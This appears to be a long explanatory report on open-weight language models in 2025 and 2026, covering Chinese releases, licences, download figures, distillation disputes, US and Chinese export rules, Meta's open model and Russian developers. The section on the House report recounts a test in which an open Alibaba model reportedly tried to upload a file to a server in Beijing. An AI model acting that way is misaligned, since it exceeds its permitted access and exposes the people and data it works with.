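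| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu | 424 billion | 47 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
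| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |
| September 2025 | LongCat-Flash | Meituan | 560 billion | About 27 billion | MIT |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 744 billion | 40 billion | MIT |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Weights promised at launch |

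The figures are for the largest version in each family. Alibaba also released many small versions, which matters for the download counts below. DeepSeek's V4, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

American firms released much smaller open models than Chinese firms did. The largest new American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters in five of the first seven months of 2026, while the largest Chinese one ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion, according to Hugging Face figures in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). The strongest open models in this period were also mostly Chinese. Taboga notes that before Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, about five points below the best closed model.

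Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. The model is an extreme example of the mixture-of-experts design, using only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

But K3 was not a cheap substitute, as R1 had been. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, though K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of tests on K3, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. K3 also produced text at less than half the speed of either model.

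Investors reacted differently this time. From 15 to 17 July, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, MiniMax's 17.1% and Zhipu's 35.1%. Taboga suggests that a new supplier of strong models mainly threatened firms that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, hardly fell. Renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider drop in chip shares also affected the markets that week, so the figures support this explanation but do not prove it.

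K3 is also too large for most people to run. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is between four and five bits per parameter. Just holding them in memory would take three standard servers with eight H100 chips each. The right to download the model is therefore mainly useful to companies, universities and cloud providers.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and said it would publish the weights the following week. It had kept earlier Max models closed. Alibaba charged foreign customers $6 per million output tokens, well below Moonshot's price (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*).

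Meituan, best known for food delivery, is one of several large firms from other industries that now build models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared the trend to DoorDash, Apple and Epic Games all competing with OpenAI. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips, which makes the model important for judging American export controls. Huawei and its partners had trained PanGu-α on Chinese chips in 2021, but nearly all the best-known Chinese models since then had used Nvidia's. LongCat 2.0 shows that training without Nvidia is possible, but showing that the cost is similar would require figures for chip-hours and failed runs.

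### Licences and disclosure

Chinese firms have mostly chosen permissive licences. Hugging Face examined 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters and found that 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). None were limited to non-commercial use. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, required the company's largest competitors to get its permission.

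Some of the strongest models have come with more conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot wrote a new licence for K3 with its own commercial threshold, although some reports described it as a modified MIT licence. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights three weeks later, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, under its own licence instead of the MIT licence used for earlier GLM models. These firms need revenue, and cloud companies can otherwise sell access to their models without paying them.

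The developers publish much about their methods but rarely say exactly what text they trained their models on. Moonshot released a detailed technical report and three pieces of training software with K3, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires.

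### Why Chinese firms give weights away

The clearest advantage of open weights is that foreigners can use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. At the end of January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In the same week, Microsoft began to offer DeepSeek's R1 from its own servers. A lawyer quoted in Yicai's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* called data compliance a major obstacle for Chinese AI firms abroad. The American company Fireworks AI runs Chinese models for large customers outside China and has more than a billion dollars in annualised revenue, according to an investor quoted in the same article. Most of the evidence that this advantage motivates Chinese developers to release weights comes from outside observers.

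Publishing weights also helps firms that are short of chips. After launching K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. Other companies can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, so its use can grow faster than its developer's data centres. However, the developer earns little or nothing from much of that use.

Developers themselves have talked more about reputation, recruitment and outside help. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company loses little by publishing, and that engineers are proud when others follow their work, which helps attract talent. He also doubted that secrecy could protect a lead for long in a fast-moving field. Justin Wong, an engineer on Kimi K2, wrote in July 2025 that Moonshot mainly wanted recognition, and that few people would have noticed K2 if it had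 been a closed service. Wong's explanation is fairly convincing because it does not present Moonshot in a very flattering way.

Wong's second reason was that outsiders did work Moonshot lacked the staff to do. Within a day of K2's release, they had produced compressed versions and software for running it on Apple computers. Outsiders help Qwen in the same way. Hugging Face counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into a popular format for home computers, of which Alibaba had made 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary.

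Zhipu gave a public-interest reason for releasing GLM-5.3, saying that open weights would let programmers everywhere use and improve the model's cyber-defence abilities. The argument is reasonable, but attackers can download the weights too.

Alibaba also has its cloud business to promote. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba offers Qwen to companies through its cloud service in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu do not have comparable cloud businesses, so this reason applies much less to them.

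Low prices are another way to win customers from better-known American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of models from Anthropic and OpenAI when K3 appeared. Releasing the weights makes a low price more credible, because the developer cannot easily raise it later if other companies sell access to the same model. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed by the state-run Global Times, argued that American limits on chips had pushed Chinese firms towards efficient models and open releases. The limits may well have encouraged efficiency, but they explain openness less well, because Baidu kept its models closed under the same limits.

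The Chinese state has encouraged open releases, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference this made. An August 2025 government plan to spread AI through the economy supported open-source development, and the city of Beijing publicised Kimi K3 on its website. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it is probably impossible to establish how far Chinese laboratories depend on state subsidies. DeepSeek was already releasing weights in 2023, when a hedge fund financed it, so at least one of the main developers did not need such a plan to release its models openly.

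### Downloads and users

Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, nearly five times as many as Google's open models (418 million) and nine times as many as Meta's (227 million). News reports in August 2026 overstated this lead by comparing the Google and Meta figures with a figure from Alibaba, more than 3 billion, which they reported as Qwen's downloads over six months. The Alibaba figure is not comparable with the other two. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope.

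Download counts are still a poor measure of the number of users. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the count "a very noisy metric".

According to the AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made on the site, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that helps software find related texts and cannot hold a conversation, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters of the figure for the whole Qwen family. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Qwen's total therefore reflects programmers' use of its many small models and does not measure how widely people use Qwen3.8-Max. Interconnects found that downloads of models from Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were tiny by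 comparison, although those firms made some of the best open models.

Adapted versions are better evidence of adoption because someone has to make them. By August, developers had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, found that the Qwen total grew by about 180 to 210 models a day throughout the first seven months of the year, which suggests steady use rather than brief excitement after each launch. However, many of the derived models are only compressed copies.

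Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many different models, measures use more directly. In the week of 3 to 9 August, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of the service's 69 trillion tokens. By mid-October they had processed more tokens than American models for 24 weeks in a row. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often look for low prices, and its figures leave out ChatGPT and most direct sales by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those American firms still earned much more than their Chinese competitors. Chinese models were therefore the most popular choice in only part of the market, among programmers who wanted open weights or cheap access.

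### The distillation dispute

American firms have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in breach of the terms of service. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Scientific American reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models to train R1.

When DeepSeek submitted its paper on R1 to *Nature*, it told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged an indirect influence, because the base model had trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of this training. Nobody outside the company can check this because it has not published the data.

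There is good evidence that R1 did not need o1's output to learn to reason, which supports DeepSeek's account. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so there was little complete text to copy. Other laboratories have used DeepSeek's published method to improve reasoning in their own models. DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's models for other purposes, such as producing examples of good writing.

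In February 2026, Anthropic made the more specific accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Sixteen million exchanges would be a tiny fraction of the text that a large model needs for its main training, but they could be very useful for teaching it to write code or use tools. Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples to turn LLaMA into the chatbot Alpaca. Anthropic published totals and described how it had traced the accounts, but it did not publish the underlying records. Even complete records would show only what the firms had collected. To measure how much the disputed data improved a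 particular model, researchers would need to train that model with and without it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told people not to dismiss Kimi K3 as a copy because he thought it was too good for distillation to explain its performance. This is a significant concession, since OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has itself complained about distillation. Distillation could still have saved Moonshot time and money. Artzi points out that if the accusations are true, the open models largely depend on work that the developers of closed models paid for.

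## April to December 2026: closed flagships, export rules and new American open weights

In 2026, companies in both the United States and China moved toward open release in some cases and away from it in others. Meta launched a closed flagship in April and released the weights of a later version in October. Alibaba promised in August to release the weights of its best model, but in November it withheld those of the next one. Both governments also began to treat access to the strongest models as a matter for export control, though the limits they set were nearly opposite.

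### Muse Spark and Mythos

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April and kept the weights private. The model came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Mark Zuckerberg set up in 2025 after Llama 4's disappointing reception. In his 2024 letter on open models, Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could give away weights without hurting its business because it did not depend on selling access to them. That argument is weaker now that Meta has opened its own API for developers.

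Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, withheld its weights and let only a select group of American organisations use it. Shen (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, linked the restriction to the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and to warnings that it could make biological weapons easier to develop.

In June the US government ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Mythos or to Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model for the general public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is why Claude Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis ranked it first that month. By early July the government had lifted the controls on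 Fable, after Anthropic added new safeguards. Mythos was still open only to some "trusted" American organisations.

The order stretched export law in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Commerce Department claimed authority over an AI model itself, on the grounds that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use it. The department also counted giving someone access to a model as an export, even though the weights stay on the developer's servers. American controls had previously covered things a buyer could take away, mainly chips. A rule from January 2025 would have extended them to the weights of some closed models, but the department abandoned it that May.

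### Beijing's summer of mixed signals

Chinese officials were considering limits too. The Straits Times reported on 8 July that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month in talks with leading technology firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two people familiar with the talks said the limits under discussion covered both closed and open models. One said officials had also talked about punishing leaks of AI technology under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would come into force.

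The report relied on anonymous sources, and neither the ministry nor the firms commented, but it fit with China's earlier actions that year. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened their control of foreign deals involving Chinese technology. In May, legal experts at a round table had proposed a tiered system for open models. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would be kept offline or within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion.

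Mythos had alarmed officials in Beijing as well. Two of the sources said these officials feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that once China's own models approached that level, China might conclude, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

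On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping appeared to settle the question in favour of openness when he called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it published the weights on 26 July.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into that line. Openness was the first of four views Xi offered on how AI should develop. The second was about risk, security and keeping the technology controllable, and he ended with a call to guard against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, so it could not originally have referred to open-weight language models. Webster concluded that the leadership wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

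The releases the Chinese government has allowed are better evidence of its position than Xi's remarks. Webster points out that it could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials must have judged the risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because anyone who used an open model to organise against the Communist Party would still have to reach people over closely monitored networks. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets would be more likely to change them.

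### The October draft

The new rules were milder than the July talks had suggested. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that firms may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, listed under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

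The thresholds are in an annex. *Beijing's Turn* (2026), Token Runner's guide to the draft, went through the annex item by item. The table combines the guide's account of the AI entries with other reports on the draft.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models | Licence | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
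| Advanced agents | Licence | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents working at once, at least 200 tools |
| AI chip design | Licence | Chips made at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Licence | The technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips |
| AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities | Licence | |
| Models trained on "important data" | Licence | Any size |
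| Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Ban | Any size |
| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Ban | |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data law. Core data relates to national security and the foundations of the economy. The entries on data are therefore unrelated to how good a model is.

The three tests for the largest models are alternatives, so a model needs to meet only one. Caixin's summary of the draft (财新网, 2026) gave only the limit of 2 trillion parameters, and that is probably the one most likely to matter for Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 95 billion of them are active for each token. By the usual formula for training compute, Alibaba would have reached 10^26 FLOP only by training it on

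10^26 / (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens,

about twelve times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The position is reversed for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. If its developer followed the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would pass 10^26 FLOP at about 900 billion parameters, less than half the size limit.

The ranking test is harder to apply. The annex bases it on a model's rank in mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, so a small model could need a licence at launch but not six months later, once enough rivals had overtaken it. The result would also depend on which evaluations officials chose.

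The abandoned American rule of January 2025 used the same figure of 10^26 FLOP, but it applied only to closed models, not open weights, and it varied by destination. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, presented China's approach as fairer because its thresholds are the same for every country. However, officials who decide on individual licences can still take the buyer's country into account.

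### What the draft leaves alone

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit, but it is excluded because its weights have been public since July.

For everything newer, the ministry's answers to reporters matter more than the announcement. Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), in Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation, reported that officials would apply the controls when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The controls do not cover letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app, website or software subscription, or putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. They do cover installing the full model on computers abroad.

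New open-source releases also need a licence, but they qualify for automatic ones, and the ministry aims to let developers release them almost as soon as they have filed the paperwork. The ministry uses "open source" loosely, and in practice the term evidently includes open-weight models released without their training data.

The two governments differ most on remote use of models. In June the Commerce Department treated the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, while the Chinese draft expressly leaves such use unrestricted. The American approach makes sense for a government that worries about what a foreign user might do with a model. The Chinese approach protects the know-how inside the model and lets Chinese firms keep selling the service.

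News reports such as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the draft as part of China's rivalry with the United States. The ministry called it routine and said that it was not aimed at any country. The ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, which gives its claim some support, but earlier revisions did not single out the models that most of the world's open-weight developers build on. CCTV News' transcript of the ministry's answers (央视新闻, 2026) also records a promise to drop technologies from the list as they become outdated. That promise matters because a fixed limit of 2 trillion parameters, which covered very few models in October 2026, could cover many more within a year or two.

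### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese developer has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters without using core or important data, and has not yet published anything about it. The model counts as restricted because it is over the size limit. The developer's obligations from there depend on how it wants to offer the model abroad.

| How the developer offers the model | Under the draft, once in force | Since 16 October 2026 |
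|---|---|---|
| API on servers in China | No licence | No registration |
| Open weights for anyone to download | Licence, granted automatically | Registration before release |
| Private licence for a foreign company to run the model on its own servers | Licence, which the ministry could refuse | Registration before export |

In the first case no technology leaves the country. Foreign customers send requests and get text back. If the developer copied the weights to a data centre in Europe to speed up responses there, that would be an export, but the ministry has said that a firm's own cloud abroad can qualify for an automatic licence.

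The exclusion for APIs covers only restricted models. If the developer had trained the model on core data, the draft would ban its export, and nothing in the ministry's answers suggests that offering it through an API would avoid the ban.

Oddly, the developer would find it easier to release the weights to the whole world than to license them to one company in, say, Singapore, even though that company could download the released weights. This is defensible because an open release helps Chinese programmers as much as foreign ones and supports the policy that Xi described, whereas a private deal might include training methods and engineering help that never become public. But the rule would do little to stop anyone from obtaining a dangerous model. Once the weights are online, the technology is in the public domain, and later exports presumably fall outside the catalogue.

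Automatic licensing does give the government notice of each large release and a procedure it can tighten, both of which it lacked before. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was not closing off the supply of open models but was "making clear that it can". The worked example supports that reading, because to stop a release, officials would only need to move open weights from the automatic procedure to the ordinary one.

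### Registration and the end of the comment period

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on the Ministry of Commerce's website. This applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and letting its owner come under foreign control. It also applies to exports that were already under way. Exporters must give both parties' names, the destination, the purpose and the expected value.

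DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week and went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October, as Token Runner notes. Registering is a duty to inform the ministry and confers no licence, so *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, overstates MiniMax's registration by calling it an approval. Still, officials let both firms proceed quickly, which is the best evidence so far of how they treat open weights under the new system.

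Developers also seem to have had some influence on the draft. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adjusted several of the AI entries over the preceding months, partly in response to companies' concerns, and that firms now mainly wanted clearer instructions. Yuyuan Tantian has good reason to reassure foreign customers, but the lawyers' description fits the meetings Reuters reported in July. The announcement omits the more drastic ideas from those meetings, about investors and the national security law.

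The comment period closed on 15 November, but exporters must still register until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue and bring it into force.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after comments closed, and did not release the weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, by coincidence exactly the size in the example. Developers can use it through Alibaba's API for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The output price is a quarter lower than Alibaba charged foreign customers for Qwen3.8-Max in August.

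Qwen4-Max is a strong model with uneven results. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, gives scores from Alibaba's own charts. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it scored 48.5, well below Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Alibaba also reported that the average cost per task on its internal office-work test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

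Alibaba released the largest models of several Qwen generations, such as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. But the models it sold under the Max name were a separate and stronger line, and it kept both Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Stan's article is therefore only partly right to contrast the closed weights with "earlier Qwen flagships". Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, because Alibaba promised its weights at launch. With Qwen4-Max, the company went back to giving away good models and selling the best one. The change is much smaller when measured from January 2025 than from August 2026.

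The draft export rules did not require Alibaba to keep its model closed either. An open release would have needed only a registration in November, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had just shown that this was no great obstacle. A cautious company might still have preferred to wait for the final text, but Alibaba had released closed Max models before anyone proposed such rules, so commercial reasons are enough to explain its decision.

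### Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo

The United States moved towards more open weights that autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the day before the Chinese ministries published their draft. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta did not claim that it was the best open model in the world. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed it somewhat above Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. But he thought that it and one other new model had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open weights, and that American ones had gone from irrelevant to "behind but relevant".

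Meta advertised that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. Each machine can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so two have enough for the weights at 8 bits per parameter, which take up 816 gigabytes, but not at 16 bits, which take up 1,632. Generating each token requires reading the active parameters, about 42 gigabytes at 8 bits, and Apple's chip reads 1.2 terabytes per second. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Kimi K3, by comparison, needs three servers with eight H100 chips each. Two fully equipped desktop computers are expensive, but a small company or a university department could afford them.

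Meta kept its best models closed. A few days earlier it had presented Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert ranked close to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. The open version of Muse Spark was not the newest in its family either. Some observers noticed that it scored below Muse Spark 1.3 and suspected that safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, in which case the extra safety training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. OpenAI had similarly released gpt-oss openly in August 2025 while keeping the stronger GPT-5 closed.

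Meta added the extra training because outsiders can run the model without the filters that surround Meta's own services. Meta reported that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework, which deals with the most severe risks, and advised developers to add their own safeguards. It did not claim that the training would survive a determined attempt to remove it.

The licence is more restrictive than Llama's was. Lambert lists its main conditions:

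- A company with revenue of more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta before it can put the model in a product.
- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Users must accept Meta's policy on acceptable uses.
- The conditions extend to modified versions and to the model's output, which makes it legally uncertain whether developers can train other models on that output.

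Companies of any size may use the model internally, but the revenue limit affects far more firms than Llama's old threshold of 700 million monthly users. The condition on output partly reverses Meta's decision with Llama 3.1 to let developers use Llama's answers to improve other models. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He still calls the terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. The acceptable-use policy alone would disqualify the model as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

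The other new model Lambert meant was Beam, the first from the American start-up Reflection AI. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024. It began with autonomous coding agents and turned to open frontier models only in October 2025, when it raised $2 billion. Reflection announced Beam's scores in the same week as Meta's release, but Meta's model was stronger and its weights came out before Beam's. Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, leaving out Beam and Meta's model. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Like Alibaba, Amazon can earn money from a free model when customers run the model on its cloud.

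### The House report on Chinese models

American politicians had by then begun to treat the popularity of Chinese weights as a security problem. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says the chairmen found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

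The chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. These recommendations are not law, and they would not restrict most private use, including use unrelated to government work by the three companies the chairmen named.

The size of the security risk is hard to judge. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers does not send its data to China by doing so, but the model itself might still behave badly, for instance when it works as an agent with access to files and the internet. At least one such case has been reported. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, as Stan recounts. Cohere sells competing models to businesses, and a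 single incident cannot show whether anyone intended the behaviour. But a buyer would struggle to rule out such a fault by inspecting the weights, and American agents have misbehaved in comparable ways.

Meta's licence also complicates the recommendation to build up American alternatives. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor all earn far more than $20 million a month, so none of them could build a product on Muse Spark Open without first negotiating with Meta. Many of the Chinese models that the chairmen want to replace have permissive licences with no such condition.

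## Russia: Yandex and Sber from 2020 to 2026

Russian companies also build on Chinese open weights. The language model that Yandex put into its Alice assistant in October 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3 with further training, much of it to improve its Russian. Yandex had trained its own 100-billion-parameter model from scratch and released it for free in June 2022, and it released another model trained from scratch in September 2026. Between those two releases, Russian developers lost their legal supply of chips and many of their engineers, and Yandex lost its foreign owners.

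### ruGPT-3 and YaLM 100B

Sber, Russia's largest bank, began releasing Russian-language models called ruGPT-3 in the autumn of 2020, a few months after OpenAI described GPT-3. They followed OpenAI's design but were far smaller, and the largest released that year had 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained for about ten days on 256 graphics chips, making four passes over 80 billion tokens of text. That is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. But ruGPT-3 gave Russian programmers something they could not get elsewhere, because GPT-3 was trained mainly on English text and was open only to invited customers.

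Yandex went much further on 23 June 2022 with YaLM 100B. According to Yandex's *YaLM 100B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, training took 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips and used 1.7 terabytes of text. About three quarters of the text was Russian and the rest came from the Pile, EleutherAI's English dataset. Analytics India Magazine gave the number of training tokens as 300 billion, the same as for GPT-3, so the training compute was about

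6 × 100 billion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

a little more than half of GPT-3's. At full speed, 800 A100s could have done almost eight times as much in 65 days. Yandex therefore got about 13% of the chips' peak performance, when 30 to 50% is typical. Failed attempts and restarts may account for some of the gap. Along with the weights, Yandex published advice on how to speed up and stabilise such a run.

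Hardly any developers let the public download a model as large as Yandex's YaLM in June 2022. Meta gave OPT-175B only to approved researchers, for non-commercial use. GPT-NeoX-20B, which anyone could download, had a fifth as many parameters as YaLM. Yandex chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and claimed that no larger GPT-like model was freely available for English, according to Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model*. Yandex argued that only major companies could afford to train such models, and that research might slow down if they did not share them. BLOOM, released about three weeks later, was larger, but its licence ruled out some uses.

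YaLM performed poorly when Stanford researchers tested it in English later that year, partly because it had learned mostly from Russian text. It scored about 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%.

### Sanctions, emigration and the split of Yandex

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four months before the YaLM release. The same day, the United States restricted exports of advanced electronics to Russia, including many goods that other countries make with American technology. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March. In April the United States barred American companies from almost any dealings with Sber. Russian developers had to rely on the chips they already owned and on resellers. Chinese developers later had better access to chips, because Nvidia could still legally sell them weakened models such as the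 H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3.

Mironenko described the effects in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, written for The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet. A chip for training models costs $30,000 to $40,000, and importing it through third countries adds to the price. Foreign cloud companies had left, so developers who could not buy chips could not rent them either. Mironenko also wrote that nobody had stocked up on chips before the war. This is too sweeping for the two largest developers, because in November 2021 Yandex had three of the world's 50 fastest supercomputers and Sber had one, all with Nvidia A100 chips. However, the A100 dates from 2020, and American and Chinese developers have since moved on to faster chips.

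Many engineers left too. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad, roughly a tenth of the people working for IT companies. One of The Bell's sources knew of several people in important positions on Yandex's language-model team who had moved abroad, some of them to OpenAI. The sources were anonymous and gave no totals, but even a few such departures can hurt because few people anywhere have carried out a large training run.

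Yandex also had to change owners. Its parent company was Dutch and listed in New York, but nearly all of its business was in Russia. In June 2022 the European Union imposed sanctions on Arkady Volozh, its co-founder and chief executive, who then resigned. In July 2024 the parent completed the sale of the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for about 475 billion roubles (roughly $5 billion). The price included a discount of at least 50%, which the Russian government demanded from departing foreign owners. The buyers got search, Alice, the language models and most of the staff.

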